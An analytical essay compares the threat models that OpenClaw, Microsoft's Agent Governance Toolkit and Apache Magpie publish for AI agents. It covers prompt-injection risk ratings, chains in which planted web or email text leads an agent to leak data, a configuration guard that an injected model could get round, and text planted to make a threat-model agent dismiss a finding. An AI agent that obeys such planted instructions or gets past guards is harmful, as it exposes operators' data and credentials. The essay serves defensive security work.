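OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* is organised around ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. ATLAS groups attack techniques by tactic, which is the attacker's aim at a given stage, such as gaining access or stealing data. OpenClaw lists 22 threats on eight pages, one for each tactic or closely related pair. The shared labels help a security team compare products. Grouping by tactic also splits a single attack across several pages, so OpenClaw adds three chains that connect the stages. In one chain, an attacker plants text on a web page, and the agent reads it, obeys it and sends data to the attacker.

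OpenClaw's threat model lists prompt injection under *Execution (AML.TA0005)*, the tactic of getting a system to run what the attacker wants. For each threat, it gives the route of attack, the affected components, the current protections, the residual risk and recommendations. The entry for direct injection covers hostile messages that reach the agent through chat apps, and the entry for indirect injection covers web pages, emails and automated messages from other services.

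OpenClaw rates the residual risk of both direct and indirect injection as "model-tier dependent", meaning it varies with the quality of the model. The entry for direct injection reports success rates in the low single digits for "organic" attacks on the recommended models. It adds that adaptive attackers succeed more than 80 per cent of the time against the best defences, and that older and smaller models are much easier to steer. The main protection against indirect injection is a wrapper that surrounds outside content with randomly generated markers and a warning. The entry says the recommended models mostly respect the wrapper, but that it is "soft guidance" which an adaptive attacker can erode. It therefore tells operators, the people who run the agent, to set tool permissions and sandboxing according to how much damage they would accept.

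In February, OpenClaw's *MITRE ATLAS framework* (2026) rated direct injection "Critical", because the software could detect attacks but not block them, and indirect injection "High", because the model might ignore the wrapper. OpenClaw has since made the wrapper harder to imitate. The rating for direct injection has fallen, mainly because other companies' models improved. The only protection OpenClaw has added to that entry is the resistance of newer models, and it still recommends checking outputs and asking users to confirm sensitive actions.

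The new wording is more informative than "Critical" because it names a condition that the operator controls, the choice of model. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection*, a guide for operators, takes the figures behind it from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran. "Organic" is an odd term for these attacks, because the participants were competing for prize money. The rates also count single attempts, whereas participants who kept trying broke even Claude Opus 4.5 in about a third of the scenarios. The 80 per cent figure probably counts cases in which a persistent attacker eventually succeeded, as Nasr and colleagues' results did. If so, comparing it with the single-attempt rates exaggerates the gap between ordinary and adaptive attackers.

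The index page of OpenClaw's documentation still rates direct injection "Critical" with the highest priority, which does not fit the new rating. Its table may describe the risk before any protections, but it has no note saying so. The index also describes a sandbox as the default for tools, while the guide for operators calls sandboxing opt-in and explains that tools normally run on the host computer when sandbox mode is off. This matters because the entry on indirect injection leaves operators to limit the damage, and some may believe they have a sandbox when they don't.

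OpenClaw's guide is better than the threat entries at pointing out features that people could mistake for protection. Each email that arrives through OpenClaw's Gmail connection gets a separate session, which keeps the conversations apart but leaves the agent with all its usual tools. For an assistant like Maria's, the guide recommends sending untrusted mail to a separate agent that can only read and summarise. It then warns that agents can message each other by default, and that leaving the list of permitted pairs empty, as an operator might do to block all contact, allows every pair.

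### When OpenClaw accepts a report

OpenClaw does not treat a successful prompt injection as a vulnerability unless it also bypasses a policy, an authentication check or a sandbox. Suppose Maria's assistant ran on OpenClaw and put the caterer's menu first because of an instruction in an email. A report of this would be out of scope. If the email led the assistant to request a command that required Maria's approval, and the software ran it without asking her, the report would be in scope because code had failed to enforce a rule.

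An advisory in OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities in open-source software, describes an injection that did cross a boundary. OpenClaw had a tool that let the model change the agent's configuration. A guard was supposed to protect sensitive settings, but it used a hand-maintained list that fell behind as the number of settings grew. A model under an attacker's influence could change settings that governed how commands ran or where credentials went, and the changes could survive a restart. The maintainers could fix this because the fault was in the guard and not in the model's judgement.

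The rule is reasonable because maintainers already know that some wording will fool the model, and another example gives them nothing to fix. Without the rule, reports of such examples could crowd out reports that identify broken code.

But the rule excludes some serious attacks. In February, OpenClaw rated the risk of data theft through its web tool "High" because the tool could contact any outside address. OpenClaw still lists an allowlist for those addresses among its recommendations. An injection that used the tool to send out private data would apparently bypass nothing, because the tool would be doing what the policy permits. A report of it would therefore be out of scope, even though OpenClaw's own threat model lists this attack among its critical chains.

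An operator should therefore not read the scope rule as a list of what is safe. W3C likewise says that putting a threat out of scope is not a response to it. If the threat still matters to users, the authors should record it and, if they know, say who is expected to deal with it. OpenClaw partly does this, because its threat entries discuss the attacks that its reporting rule excludes.

### Microsoft's list of residual risks

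Microsoft's threat model for the Agent Governance Toolkit has a list of nine residual risks, most of them a single phrase or sentence. Four are general:

- a policy can be valid in form but too permissive in effect
- people can approve unsafe actions when they are short of time
- an outside tool can behave unsafely within its permitted scope
- an organisation's actual installation can differ from the documentation

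All four are real, but an operator can do little with them. The toolkit can reject a malformed policy but cannot detect when a well-formed one allows too much. The entry on this gap does not include how to recognise such a policy, who should check for one or what would lead Microsoft to change the design. The entry on hurried approvers could appear unchanged in the threat model of almost any system that asks for approval.

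The other five are more specific, and each refers to a longer discussion in Microsoft's document on the toolkit's limitations. One is that the toolkit does not monitor or revoke credentials that an agent keeps from earlier tasks in the same session, so the agent may have more access than its current task requires. If Maria's assistant logged in to her bank to pay a bill and then summarised her mail, it could still have the bank login when it read the caterer's message. Maria could reduce this risk by starting a new session for the mail, if the login ended with the old one.

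The most precise entry concerns agent identifiers. Versions of the toolkit for different programming languages give these identifiers different prefixes, so a policy rule written for one prefix will miss agents that use the other. Anyone who writes rules for a system that mixes these versions can act on this entry immediately.

Prompt injection is not among the nine entries, although Microsoft names it elsewhere in the document as a threat to the toolkit. In the closest entry, on knowledge, Microsoft explains that the toolkit controls which tools an agent calls, but not the documents and other context that the agent reads and passes on. A reader who knows the subject can infer that an injection may still influence any action the policy allows. It would be better for Microsoft to state this explicitly, especially since the NCSC's David C tells security teams to treat prompt injection as a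 residual risk.

Microsoft's table of configuration problems, in the same document, is much more useful. It came from Periculo's audit and lists the state that causes each failure, the consequence and the remedy. Operators know what to look for when the stated cause is "No policies loaded" rather than "misconfigured policies".

### What makes an entry useful

The table compares six entries by what a reader can learn from each threat model. "Not stated" means that neither the entry nor closely related passages include the point.

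| Entry | Mechanism | When it fails | Who bears the risk | What would reopen the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie, skill scope | Written instructions keep an agent to one skill | An injection gets the agent to act as another skill | Not stated | A reported case, or software that enforces the limit |
| Magpie, local override | An automated check of the shipped settings | A maintainer loosens the settings on their own computer | Whoever loosens them | A way to confirm the settings in force |
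| Magpie, deny list | A list of commands for the harness to refuse | The agent does not heed the list | Not stated | A harness that enforces the list |
| OpenClaw, indirect injection | Markers and a warning around outside content | The attacker adapts, or the model is weak | The operator | Not stated |
| Microsoft, permissive policy | Rules that the toolkit applies to each action | A valid rule allows too much | Not stated | Not stated |
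| Microsoft, identifiers | Rules that match an agent's identifier | A rule covers only one of the two prefixes | Whoever writes the rules | Not stated |

Only Magpie's entry on local overrides has all four. Naming the mechanism stops people from relying on the wrong feature, and stating when it fails lets them check whether their installation is affected.

Threat models should name who bears the risk, because developers often leave part of the work to someone else. W3C's guide says developers can eliminate, reduce, transfer or accept a threat. If they transfer it, the guide asks them to say who should handle it and why that is reasonable. In its entry on indirect injection, OpenClaw reduces the threat with its wrapper and transfers the rest to the operator. That is reasonable if the operator is an experienced administrator who knows that sandboxing is off by default, but less so if the operator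 has just installed a personal assistant.

A threat model can accept a gap until a specified event reopens it, but this works only if somebody would notice the event. A new harness feature is easy to notice, while a successful injection may not be.

OpenClaw is the only one of the three that gives its injection entries a residual-risk rating, and W3C regards scoring as optional. A rating helps a team decide what to fix first, but it cannot replace the explanation. For example, OpenClaw changed its rating from "Critical", which gave Maria reason to worry, to "model-tier dependent", from which she can learn that her choice of model and permissions will make a difference.

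Microsoft's entry on permissive policies would be more helpful if it followed an example through. For Maria's assistant, it could read:

> The mail tool checks each recipient against Maria's contact list. The check does not protect her if anyone else can add a contact, for example through a feature that saves addresses from incoming mail. Maria's firm bears the risk because it decides which features to turn on. The firm will review the check whenever a new feature can change the contact list.

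This is only a few sentences longer than Microsoft's entry, and an auditor or a new employee could act on it.

### Does publishing gaps help attackers?

Kohnfelder and Shostack (2025), in *Publish Your Threat Models!*, address the objection that this much detail helps attackers. They argue that if a threat model would help an attacker, the product probably has a real vulnerability, which its maker should fix instead of hiding. They rely on Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of open design from the 1970s, which holds that security should never depend on keeping a design secret. They add that determined attackers work out a product's weaknesses anyway. Leaving a real, unsolved threat out of the document does not help either, because a conspicuous omission can alert attackers to it.

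The argument is strong for ordinary software but applies only partly to prompt injection. Nobody knows how to fix the underlying weakness, so fixing it instead of hiding it is not an option. But attackers already know that language models are vulnerable, so admitting it in general terms tells them nothing new.

Specific entries are riskier to publish. An attacker can learn from Magpie's threat model that agent-guard lets commands through when it fails, so causing an error might be worthwhile. Magpie's code is public, so a patient attacker could discover this without the document. The maker of a closed product would give away more by publishing a similar entry.

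W3C takes a different view, arguing that few attackers will read the documentation and change their behaviour. It quotes the remark that "attackers simply ignore your threat model", but its evidence is slides from a 2024 talk, not a study of attackers. The claim may also be less true now that an attacker can have a language model read every published threat model at little cost.

Whether publication helps depends on how many users act on it. Let q be the chance that an attacker finds a gap unaided and Q the chance once it is public. Let r be the share of operators who protect themselves after reading about the gap, and suppose that none would have done so otherwise. Publication lowers the average operator's exposure if

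Q · (1 − r) < q, which means r > 1 − q/Q.

If attackers already know about the gap, publication doesn't raise the chance of discovery, so it helps as soon as any operator acts on it. If publication raises that chance from 60 to 90 per cent, more than a third of operators have to act for it to help, and if it raises the chance from 10 to 90 per cent, nearly nine in ten do. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why makers should publish well-known limits freely and be more careful with an obscure flaw that operators cannot work around.

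In practice the two sides differ little. Kohnfelder and Shostack advise companies to remove staff names, links to internal bug reports and trade secrets before publishing, and they accept that any disclosure may help attackers slightly. They acknowledge that it is awkward when a shipped product must keep a weakness so that older systems still work with it, but they would still tell customers so that they can plan to upgrade. Similarly, when Magpie's maintainers turn past reports into public entries, they delay any entry they cannot write without describing a vulnerability that is still open.

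Publishing threat models mainly benefits people who combine products. Kohnfelder and Shostack point out that a customer who knows which threats a component handles can add protection where it is missing and avoid duplicating what is already there. Without that information, the customer has to reconstruct the threat model or guess. For example, a company building on Microsoft's toolkit needs to know that the toolkit doesn't revoke old credentials, because something else must then revoke them. Their position paper leaves its claims for later research to test.

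### Do disclaimers excuse inaction?

A second worry is that a project can write down a problem and then feel free to ignore it. Projects have an incentive to do this, because a disclaimer can let them close a vulnerability report without fixing anything. Magpie's maintainers treat the misuse of disclaimers as a threat. Their threat model covers an insider or outsider who gets a disclaimer widened so that real vulnerabilities no longer count. It also covers someone whose report the project rejected and who plants text asking the agent that updates the threat model to list the finding as a known non-problem, which would be a prompt injection against the threat model itself. To guard against widened disclaimers, the maintainers check proposed changes against vulnerabilities they have already fixed.

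W3C says developers accept a threat when they believe that no solution is known or that the solution does not belong in their part of the system. This criterion helps distinguish a reasonable acceptance from an excuse. Two of Magpie's three gaps meet it fairly well, since its maintainers know of no mechanism that keeps an agent within one skill and cannot control what people do on their own computers. The deny list also meets it, because the harness is responsible for enforcing it.

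Other gaps that Magpie lists as accepted risks are unfinished work. The project has not scheduled the quarterly red-team exercises that a reviewer recommended, and it has no template to help users decide how often to replace their access tokens. Calling these gaps accepted risks makes them sound more like considered decisions than they are. The red-teaming entry does at least set a deadline, with a new audit due before version 1.1.

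OpenClaw's record since February is mixed. In the February version, it said that the software did not clean up commands before comparing them with the allowlist, and it recommended adding that step. The current entry lists the step among the protections but still rates the risk "High" because disguised commands may get through. OpenClaw has also connected its skill marketplace to a malware scanner, as planned. But it still recommends running downloaded skills in a sandbox and checking the agent's output before sensitive actions. It marks both "immediate" in the current index, and both were already in the highest-priority group in February.

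Documenting a gap clearly did not ensure that OpenClaw closed it, but anyone who compares the two versions can see the delay. A project that published nothing could have left the same work undone without users knowing to ask about it.

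## How is a threat model kept current when mechanisms change?

A threat model describes software at one moment, so any later change to the software can make the model wrong. Maintainers can limit this by recording which version the model describes and deciding in advance which events require a revision. Apache Magpie does both, and it also checks revisions against security problems it has already fixed. OpenClaw relies more on people noticing what needs updating, and in May 2026 two of its pages gave conflicting descriptions of how one of its protections worked.

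### How a threat model goes stale

A threat model can go stale because the software has improved. OpenClaw's AllowFrom list names the people who may message the agent, and an attacker may try to impersonate one of them. In February, the only protection the threat model listed was each messaging app's own identity check. OpenClaw has since begun to grade how far it can trust an identifier, using four levels from "verified" down to "mutable". It takes the lower of the list entry's grade and the sender's, and by default requires at least the second-highest level. By September, the maintainers had added this control to OpenClaw's *Initial access (AML.TA0004)*, with reference numbers for looking up the work behind it.

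Maintainers can also remove a protection. Apache Magpie has temporarily stopped requiring a second person to approve changes to its main code. People who install Magpie from its plugin marketplace get that code without a signature, so an unreviewed change could reach them. The maintainers updated the threat model to match. They count someone who slips in such a change as a possible attacker, and they do not claim that a second person has reviewed the code in each release.

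A changed default is easier to miss than a removed feature, because the feature still exists. For example, OpenClaw's separation of direct messages was once claimed to be the default, but is now a setting that some owners have to choose.

A new tool can bring a new kind of threat. Most of Magpie's security skills handle one vulnerability report at a time, and the main worry was that a private report would leak. In September 2026 the maintainers added three skills that help projects write threat models. These skills read many private reports and produce a public document, so they could reveal a pattern across the reports even if no single report leaked. The maintainers added seven threats to Magpie's own threat model to cover the new skills.

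Even renaming a project can make a sandbox rule outdated. Magpie was previously called Apache Steward, and the folder where its tools keep credentials changed with the name. A sandbox rule that still listed the old folder would no longer have protected the credentials.

The hardest change to notice is a new language model. Suppose the supplier of the model in Maria's assistant replaces that model with a newer version. The assistant's code stays the same and probes of the enforcement layer still pass, but the new model may be easier or harder to hijack. OpenClaw lowered its rating for direct injection mainly because other companies' models had become more resistant. A switch to a less resistant model could make a rating too optimistic.

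Magpie's list of events that force a revision does not include a change of model. It does include a change to the list of models that may read private mail, but that list is meant to protect confidentiality, not to resist injection. The omission matters less than it would elsewhere because Magpie explicitly does not guarantee that the model will follow its instructions. Still, some of its claims depend on the model. For example, the agent checks the version by following written instructions, and a less reliable model could skip that check even if Magpie's code stayed the same. A project can reduce this problem by recording the model alongside the code version and rerunning its injection tests when either changes.

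### Which version the document describes

Magpie's threat model begins with the ID of the commit it describes, 7d31a723d. A commit is a saved state of a project's code, so anyone can list every change made since then and look for those that affect a claim in the threat model.

Few people will be running exactly that commit. The marketplace delivers the latest code, which may be newer, and the last formal release, 0.1.0, is older. Magpie also uses the latest published versions of two outside connectors, which can change when Magpie does not. Still, the commit lets a reader find out where a particular installation differs from the one the document describes.

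The maintainers also list revision triggers, which are events that oblige them to reopen the threat model:

- They release a new family of skills, connector, enforcement component or way of installing Magpie.
- A component changes what runs outside the sandbox, or what it trusts.
- The shipped sandbox settings or the list of approved models changes.
- Somebody reports a problem that the threat model does not cover.
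- Somebody closes a report on the strength of an unconfirmed claim.
- A red-team exercise or a pre-release audit takes place.

Triggers for updating the threat model work best when a reviewer can enforce them. New skills and settings arrive as proposed changes to the code, so a reviewer can refuse a change until its author, who best understands what changed, has updated the threat model. In Magpie, a new skill that writes code does not pass review unless its author adds it to the table of threats.

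### How Magpie classifies a report

When somebody reports a vulnerability, the maintainers ask in order whether each of these descriptions fits, and stop at the first that does:

1. The report exactly matches a known non-problem. (This list is still empty.)
2. It concerns a component that Magpie does not support.
3. It needs a configuration that Magpie does not support.
4. The fault is in outside software that Magpie uses as documented.
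5. The attacker needs control of an input that Magpie trusts.
6. The attacker needs an ability that the threat model excludes, such as already being able to run code on the maintainer's account.
7. A disclaimer covers the problem.
8. The problem violates a claimed property.
9. None of these fits.

A match at any of the first seven steps closes the report. At step 8 the report is valid, though the maintainers may treat an easily prevented misuse as a request for hardening. At step 9 the outcome is "MODEL-GAP", meaning the threat model does not cover the case. The maintainers then decide what to do with the report and must revise the document.

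Magpie gives the example of a report that its connector for GitLab, a service that hosts code, follows a redirect to another site and sends the user's access token there. None of the first seven steps applies, because Magpie supports the connector, the threat model includes attackers on the network, and no disclaimer covers the fault. At step 8 the report is judged valid and critical, because the fault violates a claim that eight named connectors, including this one, never forward credentials to another site. A report of the same fault in any other connector would reach step 9. The maintainers want the rule to cover every connector, but they do not yet claim that it does.

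Another gap concerns the separate AI models that review proposed code for Magpie. A disclaimer covers what these models read in the folder they receive, but some can also read files outside it. The maintainers have not decided whether to prevent or disclaim this, so they would escalate a report about it.

Seven of the nine steps can close a report before the maintainers ask whether Magpie has broken a promise, so none of them may rely on an unconfirmed claim. For example, an agent drafting a threat model from the code might find nothing that stops a connector from forwarding credentials, and infer that the project doesn't intend to prevent this. If the inferred claim counted and someone later reported the forwarding as a vulnerability, the maintainers would close the report as "by design", with the bug itself as the only evidence for that design. Requiring a maintainer's confirmation or an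 existing project document prevents this circular reasoning.

### Testing the threat model on past problems

In October 2026, before publishing a much larger version of the threat model, Magpie's maintainers ran a backtest. They took about 40 items from the project's history, mostly security problems it had fixed, and classified each one under the draft. They considered the draft wrong if following it would have meant closing a report of a problem the project later fixed.

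Three passages failed. Reviewers then found two more that would have dismissed real problems, although no past item had exposed them.

| What the draft treated as out of scope | What it would have dismissed | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for developing Magpie | A test program that followed links to files outside the sandbox | Backtest |
| All deny rules in the settings | Rules that failed to stop the agent from writing to protected files | Backtest |
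| Limits on which skill may use which operation | An agent's ability to edit the policy file behind those limits | Backtest |
| The security of the container gateway | One project's access to another project's containers | Review |
| Any fault in outside software | Malicious outside code that escapes Magpie's own containment | Review |

The maintainers narrowed each passage. The disclaimer about deny rules, for example, now covers only patterns that match shell commands. Under the new wording, they would not have closed a report of any problem that the project had fixed. In November they amended the document again, repeated the test and got the same result.

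Under Magpie's rule, a revision that fails this test may be repaired only by narrowing the disclaimer. A disclaimer that is too narrow wastes a reviewer's time on a report they did not need to see, but one that is too broad causes a report of a real vulnerability to be closed, and perhaps nobody looks at it again.

Narrowing also cannot undo earlier progress. Let C be the set of possible reports that the threat model closes. Narrowing a reason for closing reports can only shrink that set to some C′, so

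C′ ⊆ C.

Because C′ is narrower than C, if none of the fixed problems was in C, none can be in C′. If the maintainers widened a disclaimer instead, they would have to check every past item again, because the wider disclaimer might cover a problem they had fixed.

Narrowing a claim also has a drawback. When the maintainers limited the claim about credentials to eight connectors, they gave up an automatic answer for the rest. A threat model with no claims or disclaimers would pass the backtest perfectly, because every report would end as a MODEL-GAP, but it would be useless. Magpie did better, classifying nearly all the fixed problems as valid or worth hardening.

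The test can also reveal only mistakes that resemble past problems. By the formula for clean trials, passing 40 independent items without a failure would still be compatible with wrongly dismissing about 7 per cent of real problems. Magpie's evidence is weaker because the maintainers rewrote the draft to fit the test items. The two passages that only the reviewers caught show that the history was incomplete.

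The rule that blocks a bad revision is part of a skill, so it consists of written instructions to a language model. Apache Magpie has 15 test cases for that skill, including some for this rule. A model could still fail to apply the rule, so a maintainer should confirm that the backtest ran before accepting a revision.

### What changed between May and November

Magpie's change log has four entries. The first is for Apache Steward's *Security threat model*, published on 7 May 2026, which covered eight security skills, five trust boundaries and five kinds of attacker. The second, on 8 September, added the skills for writing threat models.

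On 27 October the maintainers extended the document from the security skills to the whole of Magpie. They reorganised it around a template from Alpha-Omega, an open-source security initiative, and added four trust boundaries, three kinds of attacker and the lists of claims and disclaimers. No maintainer had yet confirmed the draft. On 5 November they recorded answers to eleven open questions after checking each one against the code. They also limited several claims to what Magpie does and added five new claims.

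In May, the log listed the automatic check of the sandbox settings as "planned, not yet shipped". But its entry on local overrides described the check in the present tense, as though it already caught bad changes. Someone who read only that entry would have relied on a protection that did not exist. The October version records that the check now exists as sandbox-lint. The gap for local overrides correctly stayed open because the tool cannot detect them.

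The treatment of quarterly red-teaming is less consistent. Magpie lists as an accepted gap that it has not scheduled these exercises, but the same document commits to a quarterly exercise. Both passages were already in the May version, so the mismatch didn't come from someone adding the commitment later and forgetting to delete the gap.

They do not strictly contradict each other, since a project can commit to regular exercises before it sets a date. But by the November revision, nearly six months had passed, and the change log does not mention an exercise. Any findings should have led to changes in the threat model, so probably no exercise took place. Red-team exercises are also one of the triggers for revising the threat model, and that trigger cannot work if nobody holds them. The remaining deadline is the audit due before version 1.1, which may be far off, since the project's last release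 was 0.1.0.

The log is not complete either. The November text counts fifteen security skills but lists only fourteen. Three of those fourteen, two for importing reports and one for triage, are missing from the May version, and no log entry accounts for their absence. These errors are small, but they show that a careful project with a detailed procedure can still lose track of its components.

### Two OpenClaw pages that disagreed

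OpenClaw publishes one threat model in its documentation and another on its trust site. In May 2026 the trust site's *Threat Model* listed 37 threats and a pairing window of 30 seconds. In November the documentation listed 22 threats and much longer windows. Dated copies of the pages show that OpenClaw did not remove 15 threats or relax a protection over the summer, as a comparison of these two versions might suggest.

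| Page and date | Threats | Time allowed for pairing | Malware scanning of skills by VirusTotal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation, March 2026 | 22 | 30 seconds | Coming soon |
| Trust site, 23 May 2026 | 37 | 30 seconds | Listed as a protection |
| Documentation, 24 May 2026 | 22 | 1 hour for people, 5 minutes for devices | Coming soon |
| Documentation, 27 November 2026 | 22 | 1 hour for people, 5 minutes for devices | Listed as a protection |

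The number of threats differs because OpenClaw keeps two lists. Its documentation listed 22 threats by March, in text that mostly dates from February. The trust site uses a separate file, which OpenClaw (2026) keeps in its own repository. That file divides the subject more finely, with separate entries for financial fraud through the agent and for instructions planted in the agent's memory. The documentation does not list these threats separately, but OpenClaw had not dropped them.

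OpenClaw's pairing window is a real case of drift. According to OpenClaw's *Pairing* (2026), a stranger who messages the agent receives a short code, and the agent does not process the message until the owner approves. The window is how long an attacker has to use an intercepted code. OpenClaw's documentation gave longer windows by 9 May, but two weeks later the trust site still gave 30 seconds.

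OpenClaw rated the residual risk "Medium" both before and after the correction, even though an hour is 120 times as long as 30 seconds. The threat model has no change log, so a reader cannot tell whether the software changed or the original figure was a mistake. It is also unclear whether anyone reconsidered the rating.

The discrepancy about VirusTotal could have misled people more seriously. On 23 May, a visitor to the trust site could conclude that VirusTotal was checking skills for malware. The next day, the documentation still described this scanning as "coming soon".

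Version labels did not track changes reliably. On 24 May, OpenClaw's documentation still had "Last Updated: 2026-02-04" at the top, although the pairing windows had changed since then. The November page has no date, and its version is still "1.0-draft", the same as in February. OpenClaw asks anyone who reports a vulnerability to state the version or commit they tested. If the threat model also stated its version or commit, readers could match it to those reports.

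OpenClaw describes its threat model as a living document, accepts suggestions from anyone and promises to review them within 48 hours. Open contributions are a good way to find new threats, but they don't make anyone responsible for updating an entry when a default changes. Generating both pages from a single list would have prevented all three disagreements.

### How OpenClaw's scope statements changed

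OpenClaw's statements about scope also appeared to conflict. From February until at least late May, OpenClaw stated in its threat model that nothing was explicitly out of scope, and on 30 May its security programme page still included the line "Nothing is out of scope". But an early version of its security policy excluded all "prompt injection attacks".

Both statements can be true, because a project may analyse a threat without accepting reports about it. But a researcher who read only the trust site could spend days on a report that the policy excluded.

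The early exclusion was also too broad. Read literally, it would have let OpenClaw reject a report of an injection that ran a command without the owner's approval. OpenClaw later limited the exclusion to injections that cross no security boundary, the same kind of narrowing that Magpie requires. By November, OpenClaw had replaced the sentence in its threat model with a pointer to the security policy. That policy now defines which reports count, so the maintainers will have only one document to edit when the rule next changes.

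Fixing a vulnerability is another occasion to check the threat model. GitLab's *GHSA-83w9-h5wv-j9xm* (2026) describes a flaw in OpenClaw that could change an approval decision when a paired device reconnected. The advisory adds that the flaw does not change whom OpenClaw trusts. If maintainers include a sentence with each fix stating whether the flaw changes whom the system trusts, later readers don't have to work it out.

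### Threat models that programs can read

Security scanners can produce many findings that a project has already ruled out. To help with this, the programming language Apache Groovy has a machine-readable version of its threat model in a fixed format. It lists the Groovy versions it covers, the properties Groovy provides and the patterns that scanners will flag but that are not vulnerabilities. It also has a set of outcomes much like Magpie's. A scanner can close a finding by citing the relevant section, but it must pass ambiguous findings to a person as a MODEL-GAP.

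One entry in Groovy's threat model covers text that an attacker may be able to plant in compiler or test output, which a coding agent may then read. Under the threat model, whoever uses the output is responsible for handling this risk. A company that builds a coding agent could search the threat models of the components it uses for similar entries and add the missing protection itself.

A second copy can also fall behind the first. In Groovy, the written document is authoritative if it conflicts with the companion file. Magpie has the same rule, though it has not produced a companion file yet. Even with this rule, someone has to keep the two versions consistent. When Groovy's developers limited how deeply JSON data can be nested, so that a hostile file could not overwhelm the parser, the change affected the written document and three parts of the companion file.

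Programs are also bad at noticing when a file contradicts itself. Groovy's file is marked as a draft for the project's management committee to review, but many of its entries are tagged "maintainer", which means the committee confirmed them by approving the document. Either the tags are premature or the draft status is out of date. A person would ask which, but a scanner that read only the tags would treat the entries as confirmed and close reports because of them.

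### What upkeep costs a small project

The work of keeping a threat model current grows with its length. Magpie's has 100 entries: 36 claims, 17 disclaimers, 36 controls and 11 accepted gaps. If each entry had a 1 per cent chance of becoming wrong in any month, about six would be wrong after six months. A document with five entries would have a 26 per cent chance of containing any error over the same period, and a maintainer could reread it in minutes.

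A small project may therefore do better with a short threat model that stays accurate. The Apache Software Foundation tells its projects that a security model can be very simple, and that the people who deploy the software should ideally build a wider one for their whole system. For an agent like Maria's, a page could name the commit and the language model in use, list who can send the agent text and what the agent can do without approval, and state which protections are missing.

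Projects can also borrow structure from each other. Apache APISIX's *Threat Model* (2026), for software that manages traffic to web services, uses similar tags to show where each claim came from. In a proposed change to Apache Camel, which connects business applications, oscerd wrote down the outcomes that reviewers had already been using informally and made no new promises. This kind of step takes little work because it records decisions already made.

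Some projects generate part of the threat model document from code. The maintainers of Dfetch, a small tool that fetches outside code for software projects, describe its threat model in Python, and one command redraws the diagrams and produces a report. They began with what they need to protect and the controls they already have, and left the list of threats for later. Generating the report keeps it consistent with the Python description, but if the software changes and nobody updates that description, the new report will also be out of date.

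AI agents can reduce the work of finding what changed. The *incremental orchestrator*, a set of instructions for coding assistants, has one agent update an earlier threat model from a chosen commit and a second agent check the result. This could suit a project with one or two maintainers, who rarely have time to reread everything. Under Magpie's rules, though, a maintainer must check whatever the agent infers from the code before it counts as confirmed, so the project saves time on drafting but not on deciding what it promises.
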